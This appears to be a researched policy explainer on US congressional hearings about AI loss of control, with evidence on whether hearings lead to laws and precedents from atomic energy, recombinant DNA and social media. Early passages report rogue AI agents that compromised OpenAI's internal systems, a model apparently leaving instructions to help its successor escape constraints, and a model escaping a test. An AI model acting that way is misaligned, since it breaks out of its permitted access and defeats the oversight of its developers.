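One of Kokotajlo's two recommendations was much greater openness about incidents. He said that there had been several groups of rogue agents and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal systems, but that METR could examine only one incident during its six-day visit. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaurs that got out.

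He also wanted companies to use less of their computing power for AI research and development. Recent estimates put the share at around half for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Cutting it to 10%, the figure he gave as an example, would reduce the computing power for that work by about four-fifths and free about 40% of the total for safety research and serving customers. He wanted the government to intervene, but he did not explain in his spoken statement how it would measure each company's share. That matters because a company could be tempted to relabel some of its research as safety work.

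A week after the hearing, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the ranking Democrat on Senate Commerce, published principles for AI regulation that included federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The timing doesn't show that the hearing influenced her, because members had been calling for action since July.

### Has Congress held "almost zero" hearings?

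Congress has held a number of hearings on AI, but very few on loss of control. Campaigners sometimes overstate this gap by complaining that there have been almost no hearings on the threats from AI.

| Date | Who held it | Subject | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Nov 2016 | Senate Commerce subcommittee, Cruz (R) | Introduction to AI | Not the focus |
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee, Blumenthal (D) | Rules for AI | Minor theme |
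| 25 Jul 2023 | Same | Principles for regulation | Major theme |
| 12 Sep 2023 | Same | Legislation | Minor theme |
| 10 Jan 2024 | Same | Journalism | Not the focus |
| 16 Apr 2024 | Same | Election deepfakes | Not the focus |
| 17 Sep 2024 | Same | Insiders' views | Major theme |
| 25 Jun 2025 | House China committee, Moolenaar (R) | Competition with China | Major theme for one witness |
| 17 Dec 2025 | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee, Joyce (R) | AI and biology | Not the focus |
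| 16 Apr 2026 | House Oversight subcommittee (roundtable) | AI and American power | One member's question |
| 30 Sep 2026 | Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, Hawley (R) | Rogue AI agents | Main subject |
| 1 Dec 2026 | House Science subcommittee, Obernolte (R) | Benefits of AI | Not the focus |

The table lists eleven formal hearings, not counting the roundtable. Loss of control was the main subject of one and a major theme of three more. The table omits many other hearings on AI, mostly about everyday uses, so the proportion across all AI hearings is lower.

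The last entry shows that committees also hold hearings on AI that aren't about its risks. Less than three months after Anthropic staff warned of extinction, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, chaired a hearing on how AI is improving American lives. The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) lists the witnesses as two biotechnology executives, the head of a group called A11yVets and the mathematician Terence Tao.

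### Have the chief executives testified?

Neither Altman nor Amodei appears to have testified to Congress between August and early December 2026. Their companies answered written questions instead. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that 51 House Democrats signed the two August letters to the companies, and that they asked OpenAI, among other things, whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. That would have been a good question to ask Altman in person, with time for a follow-up.

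Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified twice, but about chip sales to China. He gave a closed-door House interview under oath on 1 December, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). He appeared at a public Senate Banking hearing on 3 December.

Questioning a witness under oath does not guarantee answers. In nearly 12 hours of questioning, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). He also said he routinely deleted his messages. But the questioning did produce information, including a phone call in which Vice President JD Vance offered to reassure Nvidia's board about reinstating him. The House committees published the 253-page transcript within three days. A private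 session can therefore leave a public record if the committee wants one, which is the main thing Schumer's forums lacked.

### What changes in January 2027

When Democrats take both chambers on 3 January, Hawley will lose the subcommittee chair that let him hold the hearing on rogue AI. His investigation of OpenAI will then need a Democratic chair's support to issue a subpoena. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's ranking member, could be a natural person to ask, though Democrats may give the chair to someone else. Cantwell is in line to chair Senate Commerce.

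Democrats will be able to compel Altman and Amodei to appear, but they may be busy investigating Nvidia. Hendrix and Jackson's tracker of planned technology investigations has ten categories, only one of which is "AI companies and policy." In late November its entries were largely about Huang. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Kim wanted Huang and two cabinet secretaries to testify under oath, and Ruben Gallego wanted to know who had traded Nvidia's stock before the company announced his return. These are serious questions about export controls and corruption, but Congress could spend months of committee time on them without learning anything about whether a developer can control its models.

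Voters may also push the agenda towards other subjects. Hickok and Rotenberg cite an NBC News exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the poll doesn't show how many voters were worried about losing control of AI. In the same election, voters favoured restrictions on data centres in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. Given those results, a new committee chair could reasonably begin with hearings on electricity bills.

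### The dispute over a new committee

Several Democrats want a committee devoted to AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called on 29 September for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate policy, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. The case for it is that existing committees overlap.

The idea of a select committee became part of a leadership contest after the midterms. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asking them to consider one with real power and resources (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). It would work alongside the existing committees and keep constant attention on AI. Hickenlooper also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement. But he wrote that the committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI, and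 Republicans are unlikely to join a committee on those terms.

Van Hollen preferred a joint committee, with members from both parties and both chambers. In his reply to Hickenlooper, he argued that AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate, and that a joint committee could hear from a range of experts and develop bipartisan bills. Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen also wanted to strengthen oversight by the existing committees and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Few members or staff can judge a company's technical claims, and the office would help with that problem, which a new committee can't solve alone.

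*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that automated AI research could threaten the whole world and that Congress has little time to act. Its proposal gives a joint committee a specific danger to examine, close to the one Kokotajlo described. That would make it harder for the committee to spend its first year on jobs and data centres.

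A new committee would also take months to set up, and that delay matters if the danger is as close as the committee's supporters think. Both chambers would have to agree to create a joint committee, then choose its members, hire staff and settle its powers. A select committee usually can't send bills to the full chamber unless the resolution that creates it says so. Without that power, it could hold excellent hearings but would then have to hand its conclusions to the same standing committees. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946, had the power to write bills.

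Existing chairs also have an interest in keeping the subject in their committees. Cruz, who chairs Senate Commerce until January, and Cantwell would both lose influence to a strong new committee. They could also reasonably argue that Commerce already has staff, subpoena power and authority over legislation. A chair who wanted to examine loss of control could start in January without waiting for anyone.

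On 20 November, Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set limits on AI quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026). Schumer defeated Van Hollen in the election for majority leader on 1 December (CBS News, *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). In November, Schumer's spokesperson had told Newsweek that Schumer had worked for months with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda so that they could "hit the ground running" in January. That suggests Schumer will rely on the existing committees first, although he could still support a new one. A constituent who wants a hearing early in 2027 would do better to write to the chair of a standing committee now than to wait for a committee that Congress may never create.

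## Do hearings lead to laws?

Some hearings help to produce laws, but nobody has measured how often a law passes because of a hearing. Congress sometimes passes a bill without a hearing, and many hearings are not followed by a law. The strongest evidence on the effects of hearings is about federal agencies, which seem to change their behaviour a little after a committee questions them.

### The odds for an ordinary bill

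The 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024, is the latest with complete figures. Its members introduced more than 16,000 bills and joint resolutions, and 274 became law, or less than 2%. The real odds are slightly better because party leaders often fold the text of small bills into large ones. Committees typically act on roughly one bill in ten, for example by holding a hearing or a markup, and let the rest lapse.

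Chairs hold hearings on bills they already mean to move, so a higher success rate among those bills doesn't show that hearings help. If committees acted on 1,600 of 16,000 bills and all 274 laws came from that group, a bill with committee action had about a one in six chance of becoming law, and every other bill had none. But a gap like this could appear even if hearings changed nobody's mind. Suppose a chair receives 100 bills, and party leaders have promised floor votes on eight of them. The chair holds hearings on those eight and on two more as favours to colleagues. If five of the eight become law, half of the bills with hearings have succeeded and none of the others have.

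To measure the effect of hearings, researchers would need some that were held for reasons unrelated to a bill's chance of passing. Committee chairs are unlikely to let a researcher schedule hearings at random, the way Bergan randomized constituents' emails.

A bill can pass without its own hearing, as the 2017 tax law did. The Senate Finance Committee had held several hearings on tax reform in earlier years but none on the bill itself, which Republicans took through both chambers in five weeks, according to *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity* (Lewallen, Theriault and Jones, 2020). Congress did hold hearings on social media in 2018, and members of both parties agreed that the country increasingly needed new rules, but months later no bill on the subject had reached a markup, according to Roll Call's *Congress waits for a reboot but gets the spinning wheel* (2018).

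A hearing can still be good news for a bill's supporters, because it may show that the chair wants the bill to pass. It may also be a favour that leads to no further action. A campaign can try to find out which by asking the chair's staff whether they plan a markup.

### What a hearing can add

The most obvious use of a hearing is to tell members something they didn't know, but that depends on who speaks. In 2015 the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on a bill against human trafficking. Four senators and four campaigners all supported the bill, and none of them discussed its text in much detail. Democrats didn't notice that the bill limited spending on abortion until it was about to reach the Senate floor. The resulting fight delayed both the bill, which eventually passed 99–0, and a vote on the next attorney general. Lewallen and his co-authors think a better hearing could have prevented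 this. Supporters of an AI bill have a similar reason to want at least one witness who has read the text and objects to it.

Hearings can also attract press coverage and put companies on record. Sam Altman, for instance, proposed a licensing agency in his 2023 Senate testimony, so any senator can now ask him whether he still wants one.

Staff who draft bills can use the testimony, for instance to define which models a law should cover. Judges sometimes consult hearing records when a law's meaning is unclear, though they usually give more weight to a committee's written report, and some refuse to look at either. The record can matter more if a company argues that a law is unconstitutional. In 1997, the Supreme Court upheld a law that made cable companies carry local television stations, relying partly on evidence from three years of congressional hearings. A law that forced AI developers to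 publish safety information could face a similar free speech challenge.

### Why a costly hearing can be persuasive

Most members of Congress don't sit on the committee that handles a given bill, and few will watch its hearing. They may also distrust the committee's advice if its members have much stronger views than they do. Diermeier and Feddersen (1998; final version 2000) modeled this problem mathematically in *Information and Congressional Hearings*. They showed that even a committee with extreme views can give the full chamber useful information, provided that hearings take resources to hold and reveal something about the facts.

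An example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose a committee wants a bill on AI testing to pass whatever the evidence. The full chamber wants the bill only if the danger is serious, which it thinks is 40% likely. The chamber gains 10 points by passing the bill if the danger is serious and loses 10 if it isn't. With no further information, it should reject the bill, because the expected result of passing it is (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 10) = −2 points. The committee knows whether its case is strong, but the chamber can't just take its word, because the committee would also call a weak case strong.

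Now suppose the committee can hold a hearing, which takes staff time and displaces other subjects, for a total loss of 3 points. A strong case always holds up under questioning, while a weak one does so only 20% of the time. If the case fails, the chamber rejects the bill.

| | Strong case | Weak case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bill passes after a hearing | 100% | 20% |
| Committee's expected gain (10 points if the bill passes) | 10 | 2 |
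| Cost of the hearing | 3 | 3 |
| Net result for the committee | +7 | −1 |

A committee holds a hearing only when its case for a bill is strong. Members who know this can vote for the bill because the hearing took place and nothing went wrong, even if they didn't watch it.

Holding a hearing has to deduct between 2 and 10 points from the committee's total. If it deducted 1 point, the committee would hold a hearing even with a weak case, hoping the case would survive questioning. If it deducted 11, the committee would never hold one. There also has to be some chance that a weak case fails under questioning. Otherwise, the committee would gain as much from a hearing on a weak case as on a strong one, and the chamber would learn nothing from its decision to hold one.

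Publicity can make a hearing a less reliable sign of a strong case. If television coverage is worth 4 points to the committee's members, a hearing on a weak case brings them 2 + 4 − 3 = +3, so they hold it anyway. *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* accounts for such rewards by letting a chair gain politically from inviting an advocate as a witness. It criticizes earlier models for greatly simplifying the politics inside a committee.

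The model gives a campaign a reason to welcome hard questions. It also suggests that colleagues would learn more from a hearing on loss of control if the chair usually praises AI companies and has something to lose by questioning them than if the chair attacks those companies every month.

### Who gets invited

For *How Are Politicians Informed*, Ban, Park and You compiled a record of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. Government officials were the largest group, at about 25%. Companies and trade associations made up about 15%, think tanks and universities 8%, and individual citizens 3%. Congress now hears from roughly a fifth as many witnesses as it did in the late 1970s, so each place on a panel matters more.

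Ban and her co-authors compared how informative witnesses are by searching House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 for words that suggest analysis. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, while citizens and representatives of religious groups used the lowest. The difference is modest. In testimony averaging about 1,923 words, an official used about 32 more analytical words than a citizen. A word count also can't show whether the analysis is correct or complete, so an AI executive could score well while leaving out the most important test results.

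Who testifies also depends on whether the hearing is about a bill. Hearings on a bill had more witnesses from a wider range of groups, and larger shares from unions, trade associations and membership organisations. Hearings without a bill had larger shares of officials, researchers and companies. Ban and colleagues think chairs use hearings without a bill to learn about a subject, and hearings on a bill to find out who will support or oppose it.

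Someone who wants Congress to understand how a model escaped a test could therefore ask for a hearing that isn't tied to a bill. If the goal is to pass H.R. 9917, it would be better to ask for a hearing on that bill and suggest a researcher as a witness, since the place might otherwise go to a trade association.

The new Democratic majorities will face a Republican president. When the president's party didn't control the House in the past, the share of officials among witnesses at its legislative hearings was 2.6 percentage points lower, and the share from think tanks and universities was about 2 points higher. The share of officials fell mostly in subjects the president had emphasised in State of the Union speeches. So the change of control may make committees slightly more likely to invite outside AI researchers, but it could also leave them without officials who have tested the models.

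The Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee relied on the Office of Technology Assessment more than any other House committees. After the office closed in 1995, the share of researchers among their witnesses fell by at least 24% relative to other committees. The office's staff had helped them find outside experts. Republicans also cut committee staff when the office closed, and a comparison that rests on two committees can't fully separate the effects. Still, the result suggests that a campaign can help a short-staffed committee by sending it the names of several qualified researchers.

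### Questions and speeches

House members can use their five minutes with a witness to make a speech instead of asking questions. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand*, Park studied more than a million statements from 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016. She hired 169 online workers to compare pairs of passages and say which was closer to political speech-making and which to a search for facts. She used their choices to score 3,000 passages, then trained software to score the rest from 0 to 100. On passages the software had not seen, its scores had a correlation of 0.70 with those based on the workers' choices. That is good enough to compare large groups but unreliable for a single remark.

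Committee chairs' statements scored about 4.4 points lower for grandstanding than those of ordinary members, a large difference by the standards of this study. Some of the gap may come from the long procedural remarks chairs have to make, which Park did not remove. Members also grandstanded more when they were in the minority. The same person scored 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority when the president's party did not control the House, and 1.3 points higher when it did. If that pattern holds, Republicans will grandstand slightly more in 2027 and Democrats slightly less, but few viewers would notice the difference.

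Scores were also higher at hearings where more members spoke, probably because those hearings had the biggest audiences. A campaign may therefore have to choose between a full committee hearing with chief executives, which will attract cameras, and a small subcommittee hearing, where members might ask more real questions. In either case, the chair's staff are good people to send a technical question to.

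Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, found that making speeches can help members at the next election. Hostile questions, including those to AI executives, can still get useful answers. In *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, Eldes, Fong and Lowande had congressional staff judge exchanges between members and witnesses. Members of the president's party were less confrontational than other members but drew out about the same amount of information.

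### Problems and solutions

In their 2020 chapter, Lewallen and his co-authors sorted 21,830 hearings from 1971 to 2010 by purpose. Some examined a problem, some reviewed how the government was carrying out a policy, and others considered a proposed solution, such as a bill or a regulation. Overall, 44% of hearings considered a proposed solution, but the share fell in 12 of the 19 subjects for which they measured a trend.

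Science and technology had the steepest fall, about 4 percentage points with each two-year Congress. That figure is rough, though the direction is clearer. The sample had only 309 hearings on the subject, and a fall of 4 points per Congress would total 76 points over 20 Congresses, which is hard to reconcile with an average of only 31%. Over the same period, these hearings became more balanced, with more of them including different views or neutral analysis.

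Lewallen and colleagues acknowledge that the decline isn't necessarily bad, since Congress also needs to learn about new problems and check on agencies. But they worry that members who learn less about a bill in committee will rely on party leaders to tell them what it does. The data stop in 2010, so they can't show whether hearings on AI have followed the same pattern. Still, a committee that has already heard several warnings about AI may gain more from spending an afternoon on the text of one bill than from hearing another general warning.

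Hearings on solutions also seem to involve slightly less speech-making. Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024), in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, used Park's method to score speech-making in hearings from 1997 to 2016. Hearings on problems scored about 0.65 points higher than those on solutions and 1.4 points higher than those on existing policies. Chairs and ordinary members differed by much more than this, so who chairs a hearing probably matters more than its format. Science and technology had the lowest average score of any subject, but the researchers warn that this may be changing as technology becomes more political. At a 2024 hearing on children's safety, Senator Lindsey Graham told Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that he had "blood on [his] hands".

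A hearing on a named bill is the better request for someone who already knows what law they want, because it keeps members more focused on the bill's text. A hearing on the problem makes more sense when the facts are in dispute or nobody has written a suitable bill.

### Do agencies change after a hearing?

Oversight hearings are easier to study than hearings on bills because researchers can look at what an agency did before and after one. Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, collected 14,431 complaints about federal agencies from inspectors' reports, lists of problems compiled by Congress's auditors, and newspaper editorials. He checked whether Congress held a hearing on each complaint within a year, and whether the complaint came up again the next year. Complaints that led to a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar ones that didn't. He estimates that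 hearings stop about 47 problems a year from reappearing.

In one of his examples, defective Firestone tires killed more than 100 people, and Congress then passed a law in 2000 requiring the road safety agency to build a system for spotting dangerous defects. The agency was slow to start. A House subcommittee criticised its head at a hearing in 2002, and the agency finished the first phase nine months later.

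A weakness of Feinstein's measure is that a complaint can disappear from the record because inspectors and editorial writers moved on to something else, not because the agency fixed the problem. He also found that committees choose their targets carefully and are more likely to hold hearings when their own views are close to the full chamber's. An agency has most to fear when the chamber might pass a law to punish it, so some of the targeted agencies might have changed course even without a hearing.

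In *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, Ban and Hill (2025) studied one problem that both parties want to solve, federal payments that should not have been made or were the wrong amount. These payments totalled $247 billion in the 2022 fiscal year. Ban and Hill compared agencies whose officials had to testify about them with agencies whose officials did not. An agency's reported error rate tended to rise in the year of a hearing, probably because staff began looking harder for mistakes, and then fell slightly in later years. The average effect of a hearing was about a tenth of the 1% annual fall that the White House budget office once called a success. Across the programmes that had to check their payments, the average error rate rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021, despite dozens of hearings and several new laws.

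The two results are compatible. Feinstein measured whether problems recurred, and many of them may have been easier to fix than faulty payments, which can result from old computer systems or missing paperwork. Congressional staff told Ban and Hill that hearings work by showing an agency's leaders what to prioritize. *A signaling theory of congressional oversight* offers a related explanation: a hearing shows an agency that the committee is willing to make the effort to pass a bill overruling it. An agency that believes this may prefer to compromise.

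Neither study covers private companies. Congress can cut the budget of an agency that ignores a hearing, but it doesn't set the budgets of OpenAI or Anthropic, so an AI company has less to fear unless members look ready to pass a law. The results are more useful to someone who wants the Commerce Department to enforce chip export controls, or the National Institute of Standards and Technology to finish a technical standard.

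Committees also need enough staff to carry out oversight. Brookings' *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* finds that the House usually holds more oversight hearings when the president is from the other party, but that this effect disappears for committees with few staff. *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy* (MacDonald 2023), which uses transcripts from 1969 to 2018, finds that since the late 1980s the House Energy and Commerce Committee has paid less attention to what officials do. A new chair could reverse that, but a campaign shouldn't assume the committee already has people working on AI.

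A request for an oversight hearing on AI should name the agency and a result that members can check later. At a 2016 hearing on faulty payments, Mark Meadows, who chaired the subcommittee, told health officials he was tired of hearing that the problem was important. He wanted to know what they would do differently before the next annual report. A constituent could suggest the same question for officials who test AI models, and ask the chair to call the officials back a year later.

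## How did Congress take up earlier technologies?

Congress passed a law on atomic energy within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima, after scientists protested that a House committee had held only one day of hearings on the subject. Thirty years later, Congress held many days of hearings on recombinant DNA but passed no law, partly because some of the scientists who had first warned of the risks lobbied against the bills. These are the closest precedents for the current campaign, since in both cases people who were building the technology warned about it.

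### Atomic energy, 1945–46

The Army ran the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Before the war ended, War Department advisers were drafting a law to govern atomic research in peacetime. On 3 October 1945, eight weeks after Hiroshima, President Harry Truman asked Congress to pass it. Its sponsors were two Democrats, Representative Andrew May of Kentucky, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado.

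The May–Johnson bill would have given a new commission control of all fissionable material and of the plants, patents and technical information needed to use it. In some circumstances, military officers could have held its most powerful jobs. Scientists who shared atomic information without permission would have faced heavy penalties. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* puts the maximum at $100,000 or five years in prison, while Garisto, writing for the American Physical Society, puts it at $10,000 and ten years.

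May allowed one day of public hearings, on 9 October. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified for the bill, as did the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Leo Szilard, Harold Urey and Edward Condon, who had all worked on the project, were among the scientists who called the one-day limit a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion".

Not all of their colleagues agreed. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Opposition was strongest at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories. At Los Alamos, where many scientists were loyal to Oppenheimer, Willy Higinbotham wrote on 16 October that there was "no unanimity of opinion here yet".

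The scientists had little political experience, but the wartime project had already connected the laboratories. They formed a federation with a small Washington office and one secretary. By the end of October the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to the capital to meet senators three times a week. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large union federation, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, supported them. TIME's *The Atomic Age* described May's committee as "flooded with scientists' protests".

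May gave way and held a second day of hearings on 18 October. Szilard and the physicist Herbert Anderson testified that the bill was so strict it would keep young scientists out of the field. Public pressure had won the extra day of hearings in nine days, which could give AI campaigners some encouragement. But the committee still approved the bill, with amendments, a few weeks later. By then the bill's opponents had found a better place to make their case, and the full House never voted on it.

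In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, tried and failed to set up a joint committee of both chambers. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, then persuaded the Senate to create an 11-member special committee, which he chaired. Condon advised the committee, and its members spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics. They held daily hearings until 20 December, when McMahon introduced a bill of his own.

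Truman had already withdrawn his support for May–Johnson. The museum credits the testimony and the public outcry, but one of Truman's officials had also given him a critical analysis of the bill, arguing that it did too little for peaceful research. The scientists' campaign may have persuaded Truman or helped advisers who already disliked the bill.

McMahon's version put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge. Groves opposed it because he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role too small. In February 1946, news broke that a spy ring in Canada had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, and senators tightened the bill's secrecy rules. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves persuaded Vandenberg to add a committee to represent the military. Both chambers approved the final text on 26 July, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August.

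The scientists got civilian control but lost much of what they wanted on secrecy. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, notes that McMahon's bill initially represented their views. The final Act allowed the death penalty for people who passed on atomic secrets intending to harm the United States. Many of the scientists had also hoped for international control of atomic weapons, which the Cold War soon made almost impossible.

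### The committee that the Act created

The Act also set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, no more than five of them from the same party. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee fully informed, so its members knew secrets that most of Congress did not. The committee could also write bills and send them to both chambers, and it became one of the most powerful committees Congress has ever had.

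The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy solved two problems that worry supporters of a new committee on AI: its members had time to become experts, and no rival committee could take the subject away from them. But the members wanted nuclear power to succeed. They promoted civilian reactors and, in 1957, backed a law that limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. By the 1970s, critics argued that the committee was too close to the industry to question the safety of reactors properly. Congress abolished it in 1977. A joint committee on AI could also become too close to its industry to question safety properly if its members came to see beating China as their main job.

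### Recombinant DNA, 1974–78

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had planned an experiment that could have put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and colleagues worried about what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped.

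Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop the riskiest kinds of work until they understood the dangers better. Researchers appear to have complied. AI developers did not pause when a 2023 open letter asked them to, perhaps because biologists in 1974 had no products to sell and depended on grants from agencies that took the letter seriously.

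About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how to resume the halted experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the risk of each experiment and to keep the ban on the most dangerous ones. Some work would require weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a test tube. The scientists thought they had calmed the public, but newspapers responded with scare headlines, according to TIME's *Doomsday*.

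Two months later Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, held the first Senate hearings on the subject. He complained that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy "in private". Later that year he and two Republican cosponsors introduced a bill to create a commission to study new biomedical research, including recombinant DNA (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017, *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*). The Senate passed it in May 1976, but the House did not.

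The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines in June 1976. Universities had a strong reason to follow them because NIH could withdraw their grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies because they didn't depend on those grants.

Local governments also stepped in. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned that something "could crawl out of the laboratory" at Harvard. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology paused their riskier experiments while a board of eight citizens studied the question. The board helped settle the technical dispute within months. In February 1977, while Congress was still drafting bills, the city council overrode Vellucci and let the work resume under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones.

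Kennedy's second bill, in 1977, was much tougher. It would have set up a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories and fine violators up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. A House science subcommittee held hearings on 12 days between March and September that year.

Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that, by then, new findings had convinced several of the scientists who first raised the alarm that the research could be done safely, and that they were working hard to block the strictest provisions. Studies suggested, for example, that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in people. The scientists also had an interest in the outcome, since the bill would have slowed their own work.

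A dispute about local rules divided the bills' supporters. Researchers feared that Congress would let cities and states set stricter limits than the federal ones, or ban the work. Harvard lobbied for a clause that would require local governments to get federal permission before doing either, as The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported in June 1978. Critics thought the clause gave communities too little say.

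Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in September 1977. Spivak and colleagues count 14 bills on recombinant DNA between the release of the guidelines and the end of 1978, none of which became law. By September 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin, and it was harder to argue that the research brought only risks.

Scientists had government help in regulating recombinant DNA research, though this history is often told as a success for self-regulation. NIH controlled much of the money, and the prospect of a harsher law gave everyone a reason to follow its rules. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA, and NIH relaxed its guidelines as the evidence improved.

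The government has much less financial influence over AI developers. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that federal agencies spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Private investment in AI in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. An agency could not put much pressure on OpenAI by threatening to withdraw grants, so rules for AI companies probably need a law.

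### Drugs, cloning, nanotechnology and social media

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began hearings on the drug industry in December 1959. His main complaint was that medicines cost too much. By the summer of 1962 his colleagues had weakened his bill so badly that he disowned it. Then, in July, the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Congress passed a stronger bill that October, without Kefauver's proposals on prices. Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe before they could sell it. Existing rules had already let Kelsey block thalidomide, so the new law did not mainly address the failure that people were angry about.

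James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, warned a House panel in 1971 that the public needed to decide about human cloning before it lost the choice. No member introduced a bill on cloning then. In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and Congress held hearings the next month. Seven bills in that Congress sought to ban human cloning outright, and all failed. The House passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not. Members broadly opposed cloning babies but disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. A 1996 law, which Congress has renewed every year, bars federal funding for either but doesn't bind private laboratories.

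Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, was presented to Congress mainly as an opportunity. Scientists told a House subcommittee in June 1999 that it deserved more research money. A year later the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* that tiny machines might copy themselves out of control. Congress passed a law in 2003 authorising about $3.7 billion over four years. Members acknowledged the extreme risk by including in the law a study of responsible development, which was to cover self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI, but they did not restrict anyone's work.

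Social media is the most discouraging case for people who want hearings. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg testified for two days in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of users. Dozens of hearings followed, including one in 2021 with Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had copied internal research on harm to teenagers. In July 2024 the Senate passed a children's safety bill 91–3, but the House let it lapse. Congress did pass two narrower laws. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a report.

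The table counts the years from the first major hearing after the trigger to the main law.

| Technology | Trigger | First hearing | Who pressed for it | Years to a law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | Hiroshima, August 1945 | October 1945 | War Department; scientists demanded more | 0.8 | Civilian control, strict secrecy |
| Drug safety | High prices, then thalidomide | December 1959 | Kefauver | 2.8 | Companies must prove that drugs work |
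| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' moratorium, July 1974 | April 1975 | Kennedy | No law | NIH guidelines |
| Human cloning | Dolly, February 1997 | March 1997 | Members of both parties | No ban | Earlier limit on federal funding remains |
| Nanotechnology | Hopes for new industries | June 1999 | Researchers and officials seeking funds | 4.5 | Research money and a study of risks |
| Social media | Facebook data scandal, March 2018 | April 2018 | Members of both parties | 7.1 (Take It Down Act) | Narrow laws |

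How quickly Congress held a hearing had little to do with the result. For atomic energy, cloning and social media, it heard from witnesses within about two months of the triggering event, and the results were very different. The Atomic Energy Act also had an advantage that AI bills lack, because no industry stood to lose an existing business. The government already owned the bombs, the laboratories and nearly all the material, so Congress had to decide who would run them.

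### The Office of Technology Assessment

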